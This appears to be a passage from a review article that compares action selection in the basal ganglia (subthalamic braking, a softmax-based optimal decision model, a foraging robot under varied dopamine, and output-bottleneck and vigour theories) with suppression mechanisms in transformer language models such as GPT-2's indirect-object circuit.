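*Action Initiation in the Human Dorsal Anterior Cingulate Cortex* points out that stimulation did not change the overall share of worse choices. That fits a mechanism that controls when to act rather than what to do, but if the extra time is useful, the brake should also prevent some errors. Later studies looked for these errors among the fastest responses in the Simon task, in which a stimulus can appear on the opposite side from the correct response. Of the three studies that Herz and colleagues review,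 two found that stimulation raised the error rate in the fastest conflict trials but not in slower ones. The third, which had fewer patients, found a similar pattern that was not statistically significant.

Recordings from the implanted electrodes, made without stimulation, also link the subthalamic nucleus to the threshold. In one experiment, patients judged whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right. They took longer when told to favour accuracy over speed, and in a mathematical model of their choices, the delay came from a higher threshold. Rhythmic activity in the nucleus, at about 13 to 30 cycles per second, fell after the dots appeared. The threshold was lower on trials where this activity fell more steeply, a result researchers have since replicated twice. However, this drop may come too late to stop an action abruptly, since some subthalamic neurons respond to a stop signal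 well before the rhythm changes.

Most of these findings come from people with Parkinson's disease. But Voon, Droux and colleagues (2016), in *Decisional impulsivity and the associative-limbic subthalamic nucleus in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, found that stimulation also led people with obsessive-compulsive disorder to choose on less evidence. The effect seems to depend on the situation. Pote, Torkamani and colleagues (2016), in *Subthalamic nucleus deep brain stimulation induces impulsive action*, found it when people were under pressure to act quickly. The threshold can also fall during a single choice, which helps to end indecision. Leimbach, Georgiev and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Subthalamic Nucleus Does Not Affect the Decrease*, found that stimulation did not change this fall when there was no conflict, time pressure or reward.

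"Impulsive" here means only choosing too hastily. In a card gambling task, *Modeling impulsivity and risk aversion in the subthalamic nucleus* found that stimulation reduced risk taking. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Subthalamic Nucleus Induces Impulsive Responses* lists impulse control disorders as a possible side effect of the treatment, but Herz and colleagues say that clinical studies consistently show these disorders becoming less common after surgery, which they attribute to patients needing less dopamine medication. The evidence supports a brake on hasty choices, which is one of several things that keep people from acting rashly.

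### The output as a probability

Frank's model predicts that conflict raises the threshold, but not by exactly how much. Bogacz and Gurney (2007) derived an amount from statistics in *The Basal Ganglia and Cortex Implement Optimal Decision Making Between Alternative Actions*.

The simplest rule for deciding when to act is a race, in which the first option whose evidence reaches a fixed total wins. The other totals don't matter, so an option that wins at 10 does so whether the runner-up is at 9 or at 2. With two options, the fastest rule for a given error rate is to act when the difference between their totals reaches a threshold. With more than two, no rule is always fastest, but some come close when errors must be very rare. One of these, the multihypothesis sequential probability ratio test, computes the probability that each option is correct and acts when any probability passes a threshold.

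Suppose that each option has its own stream of noisy evidence. The samples for the right option have an average of μ₊, the samples for every other option have a lower average of μ₋, and all have the same standard deviation, σ. For a sample x, the logarithm of how much more likely it is under the higher average than under the lower one is:

((μ₊ − μ₋) ÷ σ²) × x − a constant

The constant is the same for every option. Let yᵢ be the sum of option i's samples multiplied by (μ₊ − μ₋) ÷ σ². The likelihood of all the evidence, if option i is the right one, is then exp(yᵢ) times a factor that all the options share. If the options were equally probable at the start, Bayes' theorem says to divide each likelihood by the total, and the shared factor cancels:

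Pᵢ = exp(yᵢ) ÷ (sum over k of exp(yₖ))

This is the softmax function that language models apply to their logits. Bogacz and Gurney then take the negative logarithm:

OUTᵢ = −ln Pᵢ = −yᵢ + ln(sum over k of exp(yₖ))

The logarithm of a probability is never positive, and neurons cannot fire at negative rates, so the circuit has to represent the logarithm with its sign reversed. The most probable option then has the lowest output, as disinhibition requires.

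The two terms match two parts of the circuit. The D1 striatal neurons can supply −yᵢ, since they inhibit only their own channel. The second term is the same for every option and excites the output, like the broad signal from the subthalamic nucleus. For the total subthalamic output, T, to equal this term, the neurons need particular responses:

STNᵢ = exp(yᵢ − GPe)

GPe = T − ln T

Substituting the second equation into the first gives STNᵢ = T × exp(yᵢ) ÷ exp(T). Summing over the channels gives T = T × (sum over k of exp(yₖ)) ÷ exp(T). Dividing both sides by T and multiplying by exp(T) gives exp(T) = sum over k of exp(yₖ), so T is the logarithm of that sum.

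With evidence totals of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials add up to 11.11, and T is 2.41.

| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence, y | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| exp(y) | 7.39 | 2.72 | 1 |
| Output, T − y | 0.41 | 1.41 | 2.41 |
| Probability | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

If the animal acts only at a probability of 95 per cent, an output has to fall to 0.05, and none of these outputs is low enough. The leader needs evidence of 3.64 against rivals at 0 and 0, 4.26 against rivals at 1 and 0, and 5.07 against rivals at 2 and 0. The required evidence rises with conflict, as Frank proposed, even though the required probability stays fixed. Bogacz and Gurney therefore interpret T as a measure of conflict.

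The proof assumes that exactly one option is right, that all are equally probable at first, and that the samples are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. It also assumes that the cortex multiplies the evidence by the correct factor, that each action has a separate channel, and that the animal already knows which action suits which stimulus. The subthalamic nucleus and the GPe must also respond as the equations require. For the subthalamic nucleus this means an exponential response, which is very unusual for neurons. Bogacz and Gurney derived the equations without using the physiology of these cells, so they could test the equations against published recordings. An exponential curve fitted seven sets of subthalamic data well at rates below 135 spikes per second. The GPe data followed a roughly straight line, which is close to what the equation gives when there are many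 options.

Some of these assumptions can be loosened with little loss of performance. Decisions take no longer if the cortex multiplies the evidence by too much. In simulations with ten options and 1 per cent errors, a version with an exactly linear GPe took an average of 607 milliseconds, compared with 676 for a race model and 628 for a network of mutually inhibiting accumulators. Tuning two parameters cut the circuit's time to 545 milliseconds. These results show that the anatomy could carry out a near-optimal test, but they don't show that it does.

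Bogacz and Gurney also considered competition in the cortex. If inhibition between cortical accumulators lowers every total by the same amount, that amount cancels out of OUTᵢ. A brain with this competition would therefore make the same choices at the same speed as one that compared options only in the basal ganglia, so we cannot tell from decision times alone whether selection is central or partly distributed.

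### Dopamine sets how easily actions get through

Dopamine can shift the balance between release and restraint for much longer than a single decision lasts. Its background level makes D1 neurons respond more strongly to input and D2 neurons less strongly. Prescott and colleagues represent this level as λ. The model multiplies the input to D1 neurons by 1 + λ and the input to D2 neurons by 1 − λ, so the factors of 1.2 and 0.8 in the earlier equations correspond to λ = 0.2.

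Both changes make release easier, because stronger D1 activity and weaker D2 activity each lower the output. The next table repeats the example with feeding at 0.8, drinking at 0.5 and escape at 0.2. The resting output is 0.17 at every dopamine level.

| λ | Output to feeding | Output to drinking | Output to escape | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.66 | Nothing |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.56 | Feeding |
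| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 | Feeding and drinking |

Without dopamine, even the strongest of these requests fails to release an action, which fits the trouble people with Parkinson's disease have starting movements. Too much dopamine causes the circuit to release two incompatible actions at once.

### How reward changes salience

Short bursts of dopamine, lasting about a tenth of a second, seem to have a different function. Many researchers think they signal a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. In a simple learning rule, this error adjusts the connection from a cue in the cortex to an action's striatal neurons:

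change in strength = learning rate × (reward received − reward expected) × activity of the cue

As an invented example, suppose that an animal smells fruit, approaches it and gets a reward of 1 when it expected 0.4. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a cue activity of 1, the connection grows by 0.06, so the same smell will support approach more strongly next time. If the fruit is inedible, the reward is 0 and the connection shrinks by 0.04. Humphries and Gurney describe a detailed theory in which prediction errors strengthen and weaken these connections, driving both the learning and the extinction of actions.

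This kind of learning changes how strongly each option enters the competition, and can do so without changing how the options are compared. Humphries and Gurney give the example of SPAUN, a brain model with 2.5 million simulated neurons that uses a version of the GPR circuit for every task. Its designers added learning between cortex and striatum so that it could relearn which actions suit each new task.

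The two kinds of dopamine signal may also interact. *Keep focussing* (Fiore, Sperati and colleagues, 2014) combined them in a model that controlled a simulated humanoid robot. In that model, dopamine affected how the basal ganglia selected among cortical inputs. Bogacz and Gurney leave learning out of their model. They cite a proposal that the D2 route matters most while an animal is learning, when it blocks actions that have led to punishment.

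### A robot with five things to do

In 2006, Prescott and colleagues tested whether the extended GPR model could run a whole sequence of behaviour. They put a wheeled robot 6 centimetres across in a 55 by 55 centimetre walled arena, with small cylinders as food and lit corners as nests. The robot could look for a cylinder, pick one up, look for a wall, follow a wall or put a cylinder down. Its simulated fear fell over time, and its simulated hunger rose until it delivered a cylinder to a nest.

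The robot did not learn its saliences. The researchers set them by hand as weighted sums, such as this one for seeking a cylinder:

salience = 0.45 × hunger − 0.06 × fear − 0.12 × cylinder nearby − 0.12 × object in gripper

The last two signals are +1 for yes and −1 for no. With hunger at 0.8, fear at 0.2, no cylinder nearby and an empty gripper, the salience is about 0.59. When the robot detects a cylinder, this falls to about 0.35, and the salience of picking one up rises by 0.42. Changes like these led the robot to find a cylinder, pick it up, find a wall, follow it and deposit the cylinder in a nest, without a stored plan for the order.

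Over five trials of five minutes each, 84.4 per cent of selections were clean, meaning the circuit fully released one behaviour and blocked the rest. In 9.7 per cent it released behaviours only partly, and in 5.9 per cent it released none. On about a tenth of all time steps, the robot persisted with a behaviour that no longer had the highest salience.

The researchers then added 0.4 to every salience throughout five shorter trials. The winner's lead over its closest rival averaged 0.173, slightly more than the 0.154 of the normal trials, so the contests were no closer on average. Selection still broke down. The robot moved slowly when it should have switched cleanly from following walls to foraging, and it never delivered a cylinder. Adding the same amount to every option can bring losing actions closer to release in the GPR model, although it has no effect in the test that Bogacz and Gurney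 derived. In the feeding example, adding 0.4 to all three saliences lowers drinking's output from 0.26 to 0.20, only just above the resting level.

The robot got stuck in a loop while trying to pick up a cylinder. It had to back away and lower its arm, which put the cylinder out of its sensors' range. Normally the pickup behaviour raised its own salience during this step so that it could finish. But when every salience was high, losing sight of the cylinder made the circuit release the seeking behaviour as well. Releasing both behaviours weakened the feedback that kept the pickup behaviour's internal clock running, and the clock reset. Pickup then lost its extra salience, the circuit selected seeking, and the robot approached the cylinder and started again.

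Prescott and colleagues compare this loop with what animals do in strong conflict, when they may alternate between two behaviours, mix them or perform only the first part of one. The resemblance is suggestive, but the loop also depended on details of the robot, such as its short-range sensors and fixed pickup routine.

### The robot with too little or too much dopamine

In 2024 Prescott and colleagues varied dopamine in the same model. They first ran 500,000 contests between two active channels without the robot. Clean selection was most common at a dopamine level (λ) of about 0.22, and partial selection dominated between 0.04 and 0.15. From 0.25 upwards, the circuit sometimes fully released both channels. They then gave the robot five two-minute trials at each of 18 dopamine levels. A trial counted as a success if the robot reached and followed a wall and also delivered a cylinder. The robot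 succeeded in all 30 trials between 0.20 and 0.28, and failed in every trial at 0.12 or below and at 0.46.

With little dopamine, the robot moved slowly or stopped. At a λ of 0.03, it stood still for an average of 38 seconds per trial despite having reasons to move. It also abandoned actions too early. At a λ of 0.12, it failed in 80 per cent of trials to raise its arm after grasping a cylinder. Its sensors then registered the lowered arm as an obstacle, so it drove in slow circles until time ran out.

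Higher salience helped the robot at low dopamine but hurt it at high dopamine, as Prescott and colleagues found by comparing successful and failed trials. At a dopamine level of 0.15, the robot found a cylinder after 52 seconds on average in failed trials and after about 67 seconds in successful ones. The longer search gave hunger time to rise, which increased salience and compensated for the low dopamine. At 0.40 and 0.43, successful trials had shorter searches, averaging 37 seconds compared with 63 in failed trials. Extra hunger hurt performance at these levels because the circuit was already releasing too much.

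High dopamine also made the robot switch behaviours more often. It needed at least 7 bouts of behaviour to reach a wall and complete one foraging trip. At dopamine levels of 0.40 and 0.43, it took an average of 21.3 bouts. When the researchers fully released the winning behaviour and blocked every loser, the average fell to 9.2 at the same levels. In the standard version, the losing behaviours still moved the robot slightly, which pushed it away from the wall it was following. Its sensors then stopped detecting the wall, so the salience of wall-following dropped and another behaviour took over.

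## Recordings that do not fit simple disinhibition

In the models described so far, an action begins when its D1 neurons fire and silence its output neurons. But in recordings from moving animals, D2 neurons, which supposedly restrain action, also fire as an action starts, and many output neurons fire more during actions. Experimenters usually call the D1 route the direct pathway and the D2 route the indirect pathway.

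### Both pathways fire as an action starts

*Concurrent activation of striatal direct and indirect pathways during action initiation* (Cui, Jun and colleagues, 2013) found that neurons in both pathways became more active when mice began an action in a learned task, and that neither did while the mice were inactive. If the indirect pathway were simply a brake, its neurons would be quiet when an animal starts to move. The researchers gave either direct-pathway or indirect-pathway neurons a protein that glows when the cell is active, and collected the light through an optical fibre. Joint activity on one side of the brain came before movements toward the opposite side and predicted particular movements within half a second.

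The joint activity of direct and indirect pathway neurons at the start of an action is strong evidence against a brake that switches off during movement. It is weaker evidence against the GPR model, in which an action's salience excites both its D1 (direct pathway) and its D2 (indirect pathway) neurons. *The functional logic of corticostriatal connections* reports that single endings of cortical fibres contact both types of neuron, which is an anatomical reason to expect them to be active together. The optical fibre also pooled light from many cells, so the recording could not show whether the active indirect pathway neurons belonged to the action that was starting or to its competitors.

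Varin, Cornil and colleagues (2023), in *The respective activation and silencing of striatal direct and indirect pathway neurons*, later recorded from both pathways in animals exploring an open enclosure. Direct pathway neurons signalled a particular behaviour by becoming active, and indirect pathway neurons by falling silent. This could be compatible with the earlier result, because the pooled indirect pathway signal would still rise if most of those neurons fired during movement and only the ones tied to the current behaviour went quiet.

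Researchers can also drive each pathway with optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light. Freeze, Kravitz and colleagues (2013), in *Control of basal ganglia output by direct and indirect pathway projection neurons*, found that stimulating either pathway excited some neurons in the SNr and inhibited others. But whether direct pathway stimulation started movement depended on the inhibited neurons, and whether indirect pathway stimulation stopped it depended mostly on the excited ones. They concluded that key output neurons do act as an inhibitory gate. Wang, McClure and colleagues (2015), in *Direct and indirect pathways of the basal ganglia*, caution that such stimulation bypasses the selective input each type of neuron normally gets from the cortex. The experiment therefore shows that the gate can work, but not that animals normally use it this way.

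### Output neurons that fire more

Li and Jin (2023), in *Multiple dynamic interactions from basal ganglia direct and indirect pathways*, recorded basal ganglia output while mice changed their choice between two levers. The levers withdrew from the cage and returned after either 2 or 8 seconds. A mouse earned sugar water by pressing the left lever after the short wait and the right lever after the long one. Trained mice first went to the left lever and, if it had not returned, crossed to the right at about 4 seconds.

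Of 261 SNr neurons, 211 changed their firing during correct 8-second trials. As the mice went from left to right, 102 neurons fired steadily less and 56 fired steadily more. Another 25 briefly fired more, and 28 briefly fired less. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the levers, the steady changes reversed direction, although the waiting time and the expected reward were the same. The firing of these neurons therefore seems to track the choice rather than time or reward.

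Increased firing in output neurons is compatible with the selection account. In the GPR model, output neurons for losing actions fire more than at rest, and Li and Jin suggest that the neurons that increase their firing may inhibit the competing action. The recordings do rule out a simpler version in which output neurons carry information only by pausing.

Other recordings are harder to fit with simple disinhibition. Humphries (2025), in *The Computational Bottleneck of Basal Ganglia Output*, cites work by Barter and colleagues in which single SNr neurons continuously followed a mouse's head position, mostly along either the horizontal or the vertical axis. This activity carries more detail than a signal that only permits one action. Fan and colleagues found pauses that lasted as long as a mouse held down a lever. Jin and Costa saw changes at the start and end of a sequence of actions, whereas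 Rossi and colleagues saw them at every lick.

### Removing the indirect pathway and silencing it

Li and Jin then tested two models of the indirect pathway. In the "Go/No-go" model, it restrains the same action that the direct pathway promotes, while in the "Co-activation" model, it restrains competing actions. Removing the indirect pathway should therefore improve choices if the Go/No-go model is right and worsen them if the Co-activation model is right.

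The researchers got both results, depending on how they removed the activity.

| Change to the striatum | Effect on 2-second choices | Effect on 8-second choices |
|---|---|---|
| Kill direct pathway neurons | Little change | Worse |
| Silence direct pathway neurons for 1 second | No clear change | Worse |
| Excite direct pathway neurons for 1 second | No clear change | Better |
| Kill indirect pathway neurons | Worse | Worse |
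| Silence indirect pathway neurons for 1 second | Better | Better |
| Excite indirect pathway neurons for 1 second | Worse | Worse |

Accuracy increases with direct pathway activity, at least on long trials. It follows an inverted U as indirect pathway activity increases: it is low with no indirect neurons, highest when their activity is somewhat below normal, and low again when their activity is high.

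Li and Jin explain this with a "Triple-control" model, which splits the indirect pathway in two. One group of D2 neurons restrains competing actions, and the other restrains the chosen action. The first group also inhibits the second, through connections that weaken with heavy use. Killing all the D2 neurons removes the restraint on competing actions, so choices get worse. Exciting them all weakens the connections between the groups, so the first group inhibits the second less, and the second holds back the chosen action. Briefly silencing them all weakens the restraint on the chosen action, so choices improve.

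The GPR model accounts for part of this. In the worked example with feeding at 0.8, drinking at 0.5 and escape at 0.2, setting all D2 activity to zero lowers drinking's output from 0.259 to 0.055. This opens drinking's gate by about two-thirds while feeding's is fully open, so losing the D2 neurons impairs the choice between them. But halving D2 activity also opens drinking's gate slightly, so the model does not explain why silencing would help.

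The researchers designed the Triple-control model after seeing these results, so reproducing them is weak support for it. A better test was to stimulate the striatum early or late in the wait while recording the SNr. As the model predicted, timing changed the effect of stimulating the indirect pathway but not the direct pathway. However, the main comparison behind the inverted U is between a permanent loss of cells and a one-second interruption, and a brain that has lost cells may have adjusted in other ways.

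### The bottleneck at the output

Mark Humphries, who helped to extend the GPR model, now argues that disinhibition is not the key to basal ganglia output. He starts from the fact that a mouse has about 200,000 striatal neurons in the direct pathway but only about 12,000 neurons in the SNr, a ratio of about 16 to 1. The signal must then spread out again to a much larger set of targets.

Humphries estimated the size of that set from six experiments in a mouse brain atlas, in which researchers had injected a fluorescent tracer into the SNr. He counted the neurons in every region that the tracer reached and extrapolated to the whole nucleus. This gave 154 target neurons for each SNr neuron, which is an upper limit because the SNr may not contact every neuron in a region. Scaling each region's count by the density of tracer there gave a lower limit of 13. The SNr's 12,000 neurons therefore have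 to control between about 156,000 and 1.8 million others.

The second part of the bottleneck is the code. If an output neuron can only be on or off, it carries one bit at any moment, and the whole output carries only thousands of bits. Humphries doubts that this is enough for everything researchers attribute to the basal ganglia, including timing and movement control as well as selection.

The limit is a problem mainly for theories in which basal ganglia output shapes the action as well as selecting it. Selecting one of 1,000 possible actions takes only about 10 bits, and one channel can send the same signal to many targets. In the account by Redgrave and colleagues, the details of the movement travel by another route.

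### Output neurons as adjustable weights

Humphries proposes that each output neuron contributes a fixed pattern of inhibition, and that its firing rate sets how strongly the pattern applies. The patterns are basis functions, simple shapes that add up to more complicated ones. In symbols:

D a = f

Here a is the list of firing rates of the output neurons, and f is the list of total inhibition reaching each target. D is a table of connection strengths with a column for each output neuron and a row for each target. Firing rates cannot be negative, and every entry in D is zero or negative because the connections inhibit.

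Suppose that two output neurons, A and B, share three targets. A reaches the first two and B the last two, with these invented strengths:

f₁ = −1.0 × A

f₂ = −0.6 × A − 0.6 × B

f₃ = −1.0 × B

Both neurons fire 30 times per second at rest, which is typical of rodents.

| State | A | B | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 30 | 30 | −30 | −36 | −30 |
| A pauses | 0 | 30 | 0 | −18 | −30 |
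| A pauses, B doubles | 0 | 60 | 0 | −36 | −60 |
| Both pause | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Humphries predicts that inhibition is uneven even at rest, with target 2 receiving more than its neighbours. This conflicts with the common assumption that tonic firing inhibits all targets equally.

Pausing A releases target 1 but also halves the inhibition of target 2. If B doubles its firing at the same time, the inhibition of target 2 returns to its resting level and only target 1 is released. Increased firing in one output neuron thus offsets the side effects of a pause in another.

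In this example, the inhibition of target 2 is always 0.6 times the summed inhibition of the other two targets, so no firing pattern can release target 2 alone. Two neurons cannot set three targets independently, and a larger set of output neurons likewise cannot independently set more targets than it has neurons. Even with this limit, 100 output neurons with two states each can produce about 10³⁰ combinations, and adding a third state above the resting rate raises this to more than 5 × 10⁴⁷.

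Humphries applied the idea to a simulated superior colliculus with 400 neurons, one for each point on a 20 by 20 grid of gaze directions. Forty output neurons, one for each row and each column, were enough to control the grid, whereas controlling each point separately would need 400. Pausing the output neurons for one row and one column released the point where they crossed. A second attractive target in the same column could also become active unless the output neuron for its row fired more.

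In this framework, the separate channels of the GPR model are the special case in which the columns of D do not overlap. Humphries notes that the equation does not determine what the basal ganglia are for, since the pattern f could select an action or adjust its speed. The equation predicts that output firing should vary little when an animal repeats exactly the same action. In the example, target 1 fixes the rate of A and target 3 fixes the rate of B, so each achievable pattern has only one solution. Humphries knows of no convincing data either way. Experiments that excite or silence SNr connections together cannot distinguish the two theories, because both can explain the results. Researchers would need to stimulate small groups of connections separately and see whether each group has its own effect.

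### Vigour instead of choice

In rats, roughly 20 million cortical neurons project to the striatum, which feeds only about 25,000 SNr projection neurons, and the firing of those SNr neurons is correlated. Dudman and Krakauer (2016), in *The basal ganglia: from motor commands to the control of vigor*, take this as a sign that the output carries something simple. They propose that it carries vigour, meaning the speed, size or frequency of a movement. In their account, the motor cortex issues the command, and the basal ganglia adjust how energetically the body carries it out.

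Their best evidence comes from monkeys. Turner and Desmurget trained them to reach for four targets, in either a fixed or a random order, then inactivated the GPi. The monkeys reached more slowly, but they started on time and still chose the right movements in a sequence. If the GPi were selecting these reaches, losing its output should have caused wrong or competing ones. In mice, briefly suppressing striatal neurons also slowed movements. Yttri and Dudman stimulated the striatum whenever a mouse moved a joystick unusually fast or slowly, and its later movements changed speed.

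These results show that the basal ganglia affect vigour, but they could also select actions. The GPR robot slowed down when its winning gate opened only partly, so a selector with graded gates would also affect speed. Selection is harder to reconcile with the results from Turner and Desmurget's monkeys, whose choices remained intact. Perhaps reaching for trained targets involved little competition. Or the GPi and the SNr may have different functions, since the rats that could not ignore a touch had lost SNr output.

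*Identifying control ensembles for information processing within the cortico-basal ganglia-thalamic circuit* argues that the two views can be reconciled because both concern how the circuit controls the flow of information. It also describes a human case that fits the vigour view well. People with damage to the pallidum can adjust their grip deliberately, but they lack the spontaneous adjustments needed to keep hold of an object.

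### Competition in the cortex

If the basal ganglia only set the vigour of movement, some other process must select which movement to make. Cisek's affordance competition hypothesis (2007) proposes that possible actions compete within the regions that guide movement, and that information about rewards and goals biases the competition.

*Integrated neural dynamics of sensorimotor decisions and actions* (Thura, Cabana and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea in two monkeys. Fifteen tokens jumped one at a time from a central circle to one of two targets, and the monkey had to guess which target would end up with more. If it answered early, the remaining tokens moved faster, so answering early saved time but waiting gave the monkey better evidence. Because the evidence changed with each jump, the researchers could look for neural activity that tracked it.

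In monkeys, neural populations in the premotor and motor cortex followed the evidence for a choice, changed their activity as time passed, and went on to reflect the chosen movement. The prefrontal cortex also followed the evidence, but its activity barely changed with time. In both segments of the globus pallidus, activity reflected growing urgency and had no relation to the evidence until the monkey committed to a choice. These results fit Thura and Cisek's 2017 proposal that the pallidum helps the animal commit but does not determine what it chooses.

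This finding is a direct problem for Bogacz and Gurney's statistical theory, in which each output represents the probability of one option and should shift with every token. The researchers recorded far fewer neurons in the pallidum than in the cortex, but the difference remained when they used equally small samples from every area. They did not record from the SNr, so it is unclear whether its neurons would behave the same way.

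In their explanation, an urgency signal grows with time and is the same for every option. The animal commits when evidence multiplied by urgency reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 1, the animal commits on evidence of 0.5 when urgency reaches 2, or on evidence of 0.25 when urgency reaches 4. According to Carland, Thura and Cisek (2019), in *The Urge to Decide and Act*, the same signal also makes the resulting movement more vigorous, which would unify the urgency and vigour accounts.

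*Turning decisions into actions* describes how such a signal could cause a choice without favouring an option. While urgency is low, competition in the cortex is weak and several plans can coexist. As urgency rises, the competition strengthens until only one plan remains. The earlier network in which feeding and drinking inhibit each other behaves this way. Both stayed active when the inhibition was weak, and only feeding stayed active when it was stronger. A signal that only strengthened the inhibition would therefore cause a choice between them, even though it contained no information about food or water.

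### How the selection view has responded

Defenders of selection have had to accept that the two pathways are less separate than older diagrams showed. In monkeys, more than 80 per cent of striatal neurons project to targets of both. In *A biologically constrained spiking neural network model of the primate basal ganglia*, Girard, Lienard and colleagues (2020) asked whether a circuit with this overlap could still select. They fitted their model to anatomy and to activity at rest, without tuning it for selection, and found that it could select. When they disrupted parts of the circuit, they found that narrow inhibition combined with broad excitation was important, as Mink had proposed, and that inhibition within the striatum was important too.

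This answers the objection that selection needs two cleanly separated pathways. But the model still divides neurons into channels for competing actions, one of the assumptions Humphries questions. The model shows that the anatomy can support selection, while the monkey recordings concern what the circuit does during a particular decision.

*A Computational Model of Dual Competition* (Topalidou, Kase and colleagues, 2018) offers another response, in which options compete in both the basal ganglia and the cortex. The basal ganglia learn from reward, while the cortex strengthens connections between cells that are active together, whatever the outcome. Early in training, the basal ganglia guide the choice, and the cortex gradually learns to make it alone.

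The model predicts that if an experimenter blocks the output of the basal ganglia before an animal has learned anything, the animal should choose at random but still learn which option is better, because dopamine continues to change the striatum. Topalidou and colleagues tested this by injecting muscimol into the GPi of monkeys that chose between symbols with a 75 or 25 per cent chance of reward, and they report that the results confirmed the prediction. The group had earlier found that monkeys with a blocked GPi could still choose between options they already knew.

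A gradual handover would explain why Turner and Desmurget's trained monkeys kept choosing correctly, but it does not fit every skill. Dudman and Krakauer describe rats that performed a highly trained movement almost perfectly after losing their motor cortex, and they think the basal ganglia probably helped produce it. Training may shift control in different directions for different tasks.

In *How the dynamic interplay of cortico-basal ganglia-thalamic pathways shapes the time course*, Yu, Verstynen and Rubin (2025) keep selection in the circuit but treat it as a process that unfolds over time. They simulated 300 networks with different connection strengths, each making 50 choices between left and right. Every 10 milliseconds, they classed each of ten groups of neurons as active or inactive, which gives 1,024 possible patterns. They then traced how the network moved from one pattern to the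 next, a method they call Circuit Logic Assessed via Walks.

The walks had two phases, deliberation and commitment. During deliberation, the network circled among patterns that led to left and right choices about equally often. The indirect pathway was strong in these loops, and so was a connection from the GPe back to the striatum that could halt a developing choice and return the network to an earlier pattern. Commitment began when the direct pathway became dominant on one side. The network then almost always made that side's choice, though a few trials reversed when the other side's direct pathway caught up. In fast decisions, the network often skipped the loops.

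This gives joint activity in the two pathways a function, because their changing balance determines whether the network keeps deliberating. It may also make the monkey recordings less surprising, since the simulated circuit shows little preference for either side until it commits. However, Yu and colleagues define a decision as the moment the thalamus on one side reaches 30 spikes per second. Their model therefore assumes that the choice passes through the thalamus, the target of the basal ganglia, and cannot show whether the cortex in a real brain has already made the choice.

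### A disputed model for the comparison

The basal ganglia may therefore not be a reliable model of central selection. If the urgency account is right, a brain can choose through competition between plans and a shared urgency signal that favors none of them. A transformer could then resemble the brain without having a separate selector.

A circuit can also use disinhibition without a central selector. Shen, Louie and Glimcher (2023), in *Flexible control of representational dynamics in a disinhibition-based model of decision-making*, modeled a decision circuit in which every option has its own excitatory unit, its own inhibitory unit and a third unit that inhibits the inhibitor. No separate device compares the options. In a simplified version of their equations, two options with values of 12 and 8 settle at activities of 2.4 and 1.6 when the third units are off. Turning them on moves the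 activities to about 5.3 and 1.3, which raises their ratio from 1.5 to about 4. Finding disinhibition inside a language model would therefore not show whether the model has a central selector.

Humphries does not discuss language models, but his equation suggests a closer parallel. A transformer computes its logits by multiplying the final residual stream by a fixed matrix, just as D a = f multiplies firing rates by fixed connection strengths. The smallest GPT-2 model has 768 numbers in its stream and 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, an expansion of about 1 to 65. The model therefore cannot set every logit independently, and a change that raises one token's logit usually changes many others. Unlike firing rates, the numbers in the stream can be negative. But if Humphries is right, an output neuron is more like one of those 768 numbers than like a gate that holds back a single action.

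## Attention heads that suppress a repeated or copied word

One of the most closely studied cases of suppression in a transformer involves a choice between two names. The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". The model could copy either name, but only one can come next, so it has to select one. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traces how GPT-2 Small, an early model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, makes this selection.

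Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3 per cent of the time. The average difference was 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, patching one connection at a time, and found 26 heads that are mainly responsible for this preference. They called this set of heads a circuit.

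### How the circuit chooses a name

| Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and record its position |
| Previous-token and induction heads | Just after the first "John", then at the second | Supply the same information by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | Final word, "to" | Attend to the second "John" and steer the name-mover heads away from that name |
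| Name-mover heads | Final word | Attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name-mover heads | Final word | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name-mover heads | Final word | Take over the copying if the name-mover heads are missing |

The "S" in S-inhibition stands for subject, because "John" is the subject of the second clause. Four of these heads change the queries of the three name-mover heads, which then put an average of 59 per cent of their attention on "Mary". The name-mover heads raise the logit of almost any name they attend to, so they would copy "John" just as readily if they attended to it instead.

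To find out what the S-inhibition heads write, Wang and colleagues replaced their outputs with outputs from altered sentences. The heads turned out to send two signals, one for the position of the repeated name and one for the name itself. A simple sum predicts the model's preference well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

Each signal is 1 when correct and −1 when reversed. The name signal is 0 when it comes from an unrelated name. Reversing both signals lowered the measured difference from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model favored "John" almost as strongly as it had favored "Mary".

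Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found that much of the position signal lies along single directions in the residual stream. When they replaced one S-inhibition head's output with a vector along such a direction, changing only the vector's size and sign switched which name the name-mover head avoided. The vector carried no information about either name, so the signal indicates whether to avoid the first name or the second.

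*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that the S-inhibition heads from the name task were also active in a task about coloured objects, but sent a noisy signal that did not help. When the researchers made these heads behave as they do in the name task, accuracy on the coloured-objects task rose sharply. This suggests that the model has a reusable mechanism for inhibition and copying.

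The mechanism works poorly when there are many candidates. Merullo and colleagues asked models to recall an item from a list and found that accuracy fell as the list grew. They attribute part of the decline to crowding, because the model represents list positions in only three dimensions. The GPR model of the basal ganglia has a loop that keeps selection working with 100 channels, but researchers have found nothing comparable in this circuit.

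The account of the circuit is also incomplete. The 26 heads alone reproduce 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference. But Wang and colleagues found groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, so components outside the circuit must contribute.

### Subtracting from a logit or redirecting attention

The negative name-mover heads subtract from a logit, while the S-inhibition heads redirect other heads' attention. Only this redirection resembles the multiplying gates in the basal ganglia robot.

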